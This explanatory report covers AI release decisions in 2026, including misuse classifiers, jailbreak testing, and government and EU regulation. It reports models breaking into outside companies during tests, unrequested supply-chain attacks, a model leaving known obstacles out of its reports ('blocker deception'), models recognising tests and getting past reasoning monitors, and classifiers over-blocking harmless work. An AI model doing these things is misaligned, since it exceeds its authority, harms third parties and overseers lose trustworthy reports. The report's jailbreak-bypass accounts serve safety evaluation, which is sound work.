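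The classifiers covered much more than obvious attacks. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of biology questions about weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its newest models, without any training for the task, had outperformed specialised software at a step in designing viruses for gene therapy. Fable therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus.

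Anthropic reported that the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. Even at that rate, most of the people affected were probably innocent. If one session in a thousand is malicious, and the classifiers catch all of those while interrupting 5% of sessions overall, 98% of the interrupted sessions are harmless. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

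Researchers objected most to a restriction that users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes this restriction, set out in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. When Fable detected work on cutting-edge AI development, it would deliberately weaken its answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research.

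Within a day Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. The change also matters for testing, because an evaluator who gets a poor answer from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the restriction is suppressing it.

### Rating the model or the product

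Even the visible safeguards made Fable hard to score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes what several testing organisations did. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answered the flagged requests automatically. Through the API, which most evaluators used, a flagged request got a refusal unless the customer had switched on the fallback to Opus. Evaluators therefore had to choose between rating the model, using only Fable's own answers, and rating the product as customers received it. If f is the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, the product's score is:

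score with fallback = (1 − f) × Fable's score on the other tasks + f × Opus's score on the flagged tasks

score with refusals as failures = (1 − f) × Fable's score on the other tasks

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Fable with the fallback enabled, and it took effect on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable still came first, about four points ahead of Opus 4.8. If those tasks were typical of the index, the fallback lowered Fable's score by only about a third of a point.

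The choice mattered far more in science. Vals AI, another testing company, published scores using both methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable ranked second with the fallback, scoring 93.18%. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus must therefore have answered 37.6% of the questions correctly in Fable's place. If both scores come from the same run, Fable refused between 38% and 44% of the questions and got at least 89% of the others right. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains little science of this kind, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

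On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable reportedly refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching to Opus halfway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those that Opus took over. The difference doesn't measure the effect of switching, because the two groups contained different tasks and the refused ones may have been harder. The published combined score was 22.0%, but weighting the two pass rates 65/35 gives 21.0%, so the evaluators must have weighted or counted the tasks in some other way.

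A customer choosing a model needs its score with safeguards in place, but a developer deciding whether it has crossed a capability threshold needs its score without them. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a hacking test that counts refusals as failures would make it look almost harmless. But outsiders could not test Mythos 5 when it came out, so they had to rely on Anthropic's claims about what the model could do without safeguards.

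Some evaluators avoided Fable as well. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic, including business customers' data, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have held a copy of the questions. This safeguard against misuse therefore deprived the public of an independent measurement. Other evaluators' work was then interrupted when both models went offline for a time after the government intervened.

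### What a safeguard test measures

The simplest safeguard test sends a model plainly harmful requests and counts how many it answers. Anthropic ran its hacking evaluations on Fable with the classifiers set to block, and the model made no progress on the tasks. Nobody tried to get round the classifiers, so the result shows only that they block undisguised attacks. An outside partner went a little further by sending single harmful requests, some with one of 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none.

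Real attackers can keep trying, so Anthropic also built an automated attacker. It had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could restart or go back whenever Fable blocked it. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and Anthropic had not yet seen anyone succeed on more realistic ones.

Human attackers are still the hardest test of a model's safeguards. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Specialist organisations also found none on long tasks, but AISI made progress towards one in a short first session. AISI had earlier found a general bypass of GPT-5.5's protections in about six hours, and could not verify OpenAI's fix.

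As with the weeks without a catastrophe, a search that finds nothing sets only an upper limit on the success rate. A thousand hours without a success rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one every 333 hours. A hundred people working at once would put in 333 hours in an afternoon. AISI's progress in a brief session also suggests that some hours are more productive than others. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so counting human hours may overstate the effort a break-in would take.

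Refusal rates, such as OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, need similar care. If an attacker tries n times and each try is independent, then:

chance of at least one answer = 1 − (refusal rate)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 59% against Astra and over 99% against Sol. Astra's protection looks much weaker by this measure than by its refusal rate.

But a developer can also ban people who keep asking. Suppose each refusal carries a 20% chance of a ban, and a banned attacker can't come back. Someone who never gives up then has a 32% chance of getting an answer from Astra and a 78% chance from Sol. These figures are illustrative, since real tries are not independent and a single answer is rarely enough for an attack. Still, they show why a company might rely on monitoring and identity checks as much as on refusals. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent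 every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before people use them widely.

A successful bypass therefore proves that the protection has a weakness. If testers find no bypass, the strength of that evidence depends on the skill and time they put into the search, and the result applies only to the version they tested. When a developer retunes its classifiers after the test, as both companies did, someone has to test them again.

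### How long safeguards can keep an ability contained

All these protections depend on the developer running the model, so they lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

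If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with roughly the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026, and one matching Fable 5 between early October 2026 and early January 2027. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", still short of the early Mythos checkpoint's 22, which is consistent with these dates. But the estimate is based on models weaker than Mythos, and the gap may differ for the hardest skills.

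Restricting a model or adding classifiers to it therefore delays the spread of an ability by months. Anthropic's classifiers against distillation may lengthen the delay, because they make it harder for a rival to copy Fable's abilities into a model without safeguards.

Developers can also try to build protection into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October, AISI examined this method for open-weight protein models. It found that the method removed the dangerous ability without much harm to the models' other abilities, but might not withstand further training by a user.

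### What a model does unasked

Testers also have to find out whether a model will do something harmful when nobody wants it to. In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The table follows the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Disclosed (2026) | Developer | What the model did |
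|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, which Anthropic discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| August 5 | Meta | Broke into another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access |
| September 18 | Google | Broke into three companies in May, by guessing passwords at one and finding login details in public at two |

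METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked. AISI had its own incident, in which agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that others will install.

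Human mistakes made some of these breaches possible, and a properly sealed test would have prevented them. But it would not have shown that the models would use a way out if they found one. The breaches are also evidence of ability, since they happened on real systems, although some methods were as basic as guessing a password.

A small test can also easily miss this behaviour. If each of Anthropic's three breaches came from a single run, the rate across all 141,000 runs was one in 47,000, and a tester who ran the model a thousand times would have about a 2% chance of seeing a breach. However, most of the runs probably gave the model no route to the outside world, so the rate among those that did could be far higher.

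Simulations avoid this problem by giving the model the opportunity in every run, without exposing anyone to harm. In September, AISI reported on a simulation in which a model could attack targets outside its assignment. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's hacking classifiers.

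It is tempting to conclude that Astra was nearly five times as willing to break the rules, but the percentages combine willingness with skill:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × success rate of attempts

The results would look the same if both models had tried in 29.2% of runs, with Astra always succeeding and Sol succeeding in 22% of its attempts. Whether willingness or skill explains the gap hardly matters to a bystander, because the damage comes from completed attacks, but it does affect the remedy. A developer can try to train away a model's willingness to attack, but a skilled model that is just as willing as its predecessor needs tighter controls.

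The classifiers were off, so the result is also weak evidence of how often the public version of Astra would complete such an attack. Filters designed to stop criminals may also stop some attacks that nobody requested, because the commands can look much the same.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI runs many of these tests itself. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it avoids a honeypot (a tempting shortcut planted by the testers) while struggling with hard ExploitGym problems. Other tests look for deception, for example when the model's search tool is broken. OpenAI also simulates the model working on programming requests from OpenAI staff to forecast how often it would misbehave. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, ran further tests.

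In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over results in this area. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Hacking ability probably wasn't the reason, since OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical. A company can therefore hold back a model because of how it tends to behave, even after releasing another with the same capability rating.

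OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes the standard harder to work out. It came out on November 17 and was also rated Critical for hacking. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as its developers intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

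OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping GPT-6.1, its poor reporting to users and its tendency to exceed its authority. Yet it released GPT-6.2, whose reporting to users was worse than GPT-6's in at least one respect. GPT-6.1's reporting may have been much worse still, or its tendency to exceed its authority may have been the deciding reason. OpenAI's public explanation gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much misbehaviour would stop a release.

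The GPT-6.2 results may also look better than they should. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models get harder to control as they improve. The scores alone don't show that, but a good result from a model that often recognises tests deserves less weight than the same result from one that doesn't. A bad result is easier to trust, because recognising a test is unlikely to make a model behave worse.

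OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessors. It adjusted what the models would refuse, which partly corrected the problem. A newer model can have weaker safeguards than the one it replaces, which is a reason to repeat the tests for each release.

### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

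Many headlines confused this pause with a six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. The six-week delay moved pretraining, the first stage of building Anthropic's next model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Only the pause in general release was due to the misuse classifiers.

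That pause is the clearest example of a release decision based on a safeguard result. In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it had not yet built safeguards for wider use. By November it had been selling models protected by classifiers for months, but judged those classifiers too weak for the more capable models coming next. Capability still mattered, because Anthropic holds its classifiers to a higher standard as its models become more capable. A developer following this approach could release a stronger model before a weaker one if the stronger model's safeguards were ready first.

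Amodei did not name the models or the standard in his statement on the classifiers. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public on November 9, so either that model's classifiers had met the standard or the pause came after the release. Outsiders would have learned more from a published result, such as how long skilled testers took to get past the classifiers and how long Anthropic wanted it to take.

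Sceptics questioned the announcement's significance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company's latest products had gone on sale just before its stock-market debut on November 19. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone the training run, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is not evidence for the claim about the classifiers.

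The training delay may also have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and it comes from a model of AI progress with many uncertain assumptions.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not visibly punish its caution. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The effect on staffing is clearer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company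 that only wanted publicity could have got it without moving so many people.

Outside evaluators may be able to check the claim about the classifiers. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". If that includes the classifier tests, they could check whether the results fell short of a standard Anthropic had set beforehand, and later whether the classifiers had met that standard when the releases resumed.

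## When governments decide

Before June 2026, AI companies had the final say over who could use their models, although the White House had urged Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations. In June, the US government intervened in two releases. A Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after releasing them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that officials had approved. Neither intervention followed a published test result, and the government was still designing its own hacking test.

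### The order of June 2

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026).

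The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, in consultation with other officials.

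In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be long before the public gets it, though press reports often described them as a review before release. A company following the framework with a model like Mythos Preview would give the government access before it gave access to the members of Project Glasswing.

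A high score has no automatic consequence under the order. The order does not require safeguards for a covered model, and one clause bars using that section to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that is dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

The administration argues that the country can get the benefits of strong models and protect itself without "overly burdensome regulation", as long as defenders get those models early. The order sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The reasoning is close to Anthropic's for Project Glasswing, except that the government would help choose the partners.

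Lawyers advised companies to take the order seriously even though it was voluntary. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden suggested that developers consider building the 30 days into their release schedules, and thought the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that classification might let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

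### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in The Batch, reports that no government had previously caused a company to withdraw a model from general use.

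The government used an export control, a legal restriction on foreign access to sensitive technology. Because the directive did not rely on the June 2 order, that order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed a way to determine their users' nationality.

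The directive's existence is well documented. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government's reasons are less certain, because the detailed account comes from Anthropic. In its first statement, quoted in Padmanabhan's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (2026), the company said that the government had acted under national security authorities. It added only its "understanding" that officials believed they had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards.

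Anthropic gave a more definite explanation by June 30. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The reason on record is therefore a safeguard bypass. Anthropic's account does not mention a capability score or unauthorised access to the models as grounds.

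Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same work. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also reported that every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

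This is a good argument about the outputs in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show how far the same technique could have gone. Prompts that get an easy exploit out of a strong model might also get a hard one, which Haiku could not have written. Anthropic answers that the technique reached only its "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a prompt that gets slightly past them still produces nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's prompts produced routine defensive work that the classifiers are set to block only as a precaution.

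Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with an emergency suspension. But officials on June 12 may not have had the evidence that two weeks of testing later provided.

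### Why other models stayed on sale

The directive applied to only two of Anthropic's models. It did not cover GPT-5.5, even though AISI had found a universal jailbreak for that model, which on its face is a worse failure than the one in Amazon's report.

The government has not publicly explained why it was stricter with Fable 5 than with GPT-5.5. The most likely reason is that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was more capable. A gap in those safeguards would then do more harm, so stricter treatment would have been reasonable.

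That reason doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5. Only trusted partners could use Mythos, and bypassing Fable's filters did not give anyone else access to it. Officials may have named both because the two share an underlying model, or out of concern about foreign partners. The focus on foreign nationals also fits the legal tool better than the danger, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts.

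Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that the directive was meant to punish Anthropic, and the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back its new models as well.

### How Anthropic got the models back

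On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, nineteen days after the suspension.

The government did not publish a list of conditions, but The Batch describes Anthropic's additional safeguards as part of an agreement. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Within days of Fable's return, some users complained of blocked questions about basic biology and tighter limits on coding.

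Anthropic also committed to giving government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It promised to report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is unclear how much the directive itself achieved.

The June 2 order disclaimed any requirement for approval. Less than a month later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

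The episode also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond other available tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

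Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score high on the second. A government using this scale in June might therefore have been more worried about GPT-5.5 than Fable. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge. Low scores on the first criterion also become easier to get as other dangerous models come out, since each one makes the available tools more capable.

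### GPT-5.6's staged release

On June 26, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models that it had already shown to the government: Sol, the strongest; Terra, which is mid-priced; and Luna, which is cheap and fast. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, also from The Batch, reports that at the government's request, OpenAI first offered them to only about 20 approved, unnamed organisations. The same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

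Hacking ability may explain some of the caution about Sol, but neither a general threshold nor the classification in OpenAI's framework accounts for the whole decision. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld. But OpenAI classed Sol as High, the same level as GPT-5.5, which had been on sale for two months. The limit also applied to Luna, the weakest of the three models.

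It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. OpenAI said the government requested the preview, while The Batch's article on Fable calls it "government-mandated". Two weeks after the Commerce Department's directive, a company would have had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said that it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm, and that it was working with the White House on "a repeatable process" for later releases.

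Other critics also objected to the lack of a clear process. The Batch argued that companies need to know in advance what standards their products must meet. It warned that government control could favour a few approved models and encourage other countries to build their own to avoid depending on American permission. It disclosed that its publisher, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass. Anthropic still wanted strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer, and a transparent process that would let defenders know whether they could count on having a model.

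### The August framework

The US government finished its framework for testing AI models' offensive hacking abilities by the order's deadline. Developers can choose whether to take part. A White House official said talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

Little else is public. In early August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework itself, the measures used in its tests or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

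The framework's reported scope leaves large gaps. Semafor, citing Politico, reported that it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost models. If so, a model like Luna, which OpenAI held back in June at the government's request, might not have needed a review in August. Price is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI treated the light and fast GPT-5.5 Instant as High in hacking, and British government teams found that how well a search for software flaws was organised mattered more than which model was used.

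The government has sensible reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. Developers could train their models on published test tasks, which would make the scores meaningless. Foreign governments might also learn from the tasks which attacks American agencies fear or use. A Semafor columnist thought the main value of early access was to give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence. He also doubted that the government was hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

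Safety advocates replied that countries do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. Both sides have a point, but the government could publish its rules and still keep the tests secret. AISI already publishes models' scores on private tasks. The White House could publish a general description of how the threshold works, which models it has assessed and what it asks of developers whose models are covered. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats two similar models alike.

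### The American testing centre

In late September, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). CAISI, the small Commerce Department unit that tests models, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. News reports of the change do not mention any new power to stop a release.

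The centre seems to have lost independence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November, the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

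La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes how weak the centre had become. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was fired in April within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent leader since. It has stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

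Some critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would do little for public knowledge if the centre still did not publish its results.

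British results have filled part of the gap, but the White House wants to see models before the British do. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). AISI was still publishing results for OpenAI's models in December, but a delay could matter because a test that finishes after a model's release can't influence that release.

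The administration's other measure, an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it in September. It covers biological and chemical dangers, hacking, and models that get into computer systems without authorisation. Under dates set on December 3, the companies will hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and aim to have board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law", in a story WSVN carried as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

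By December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give the government explicit power to block models. One would require approval before each release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority clearer power over releases than any of the American arrangements, though it does not require approval in advance. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models as having systemic risk, for example because of their abilities or number of users. A provider can argue that its model is an exception.

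The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bad test result can therefore lead to a recall in Europe, but only if officials decide that it should.

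A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act connects testing to release more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did in 2025, promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, a weakness the code shares with the companies' frameworks.

California's SB-53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on the risks of each new frontier model. The state cannot block a release because of a test score. But if a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, it could be fined for breaking that promise. This encourages companies to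 keep their promises but also to word them vaguely.

New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed the RAISE Act, a bill that would have banned the release of any frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign it only with changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

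| Measure | What starts the duty or restriction | Can a test result block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2 | The NSA director's judgement, based on a classified hacking test | No, developers take part voluntarily |
| US directive of June 12 | National security grounds, reportedly a safeguard bypass | It stopped access without any published test result |
| EU AI Act | Training computation, or designation by the Commission | Not by itself, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
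| California's SB-53 | Training computation, plus revenue for the main duties | No, but a company can be fined for breaking its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No |

Legislators use computing power and revenue to determine which companies have to do the testing because both are easy to check. Neither measures danger or determines what should happen when a test goes badly.

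### Kimi K3

All these powers work only if the government can reach the company. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. It finished "The Last Ones" once but was well behind the leading American models on average.

If an American company had been about to release the same model, officials could have asked it to wait, as they had asked OpenAI a few weeks earlier. They had no such influence over Moonshot. The August framework reportedly leaves out foreign developers. The European Commission could in principle order Moonshot to withdraw the model from the European market, but that would not affect the copies already downloaded.

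The assessment was still useful. It gave defenders an estimate of what any attacker could now run privately, without filters or monitoring. It also gave governments a baseline for judging marginal risk, since an American model no better at hacking than Kimi K3 would add little to the danger. It can also help governments decide which models to use themselves. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices.

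## Arguments for and against letting test results decide

Under the companies' frameworks, managers make the final decision on a release, and in June American officials suspended or delayed models without publishing a rule. Some critics would prefer a fixed capability threshold that triggers a restriction. Others want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument in which test scores are only part of the evidence. Still others trust a developer's or an official's judgement more than any written rule.

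### A fixed threshold

A developer that sets a threshold in advance commits itself before it knows the score or has a launch date to protect. Outsiders can check whether it kept its word, and two models with the same score get the same treatment.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a version of this in law. WPXI reports that in November he proposed "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He was also open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. According to Johnson, he preferred thresholds because they would encourage companies to build safer technology.

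Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, regardless of safeguards. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". No existing test measures that, so someone would still have to judge when a model had reached the limit.

The main objection to a fixed threshold is that a capability score leaves out most of what determines harm. The score doesn't reflect a model's safeguards, depends on the test conditions, and becomes less informative as better models approach the maximum score.

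Defenders can reply that testers should keep renewing the tests, and that crossing the threshold should trigger a duty to add protection instead of a ban. Amodei's version works this way. This is a good reply, but someone then has to decide whether the added protection is enough, which can't be determined from a capability score.

### A safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not cause serious harm through hacking". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and explains why together they establish the original claim. Regulators have long required safety cases in industries like nuclear power.

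In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the method to AI and described four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could cause one. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible.

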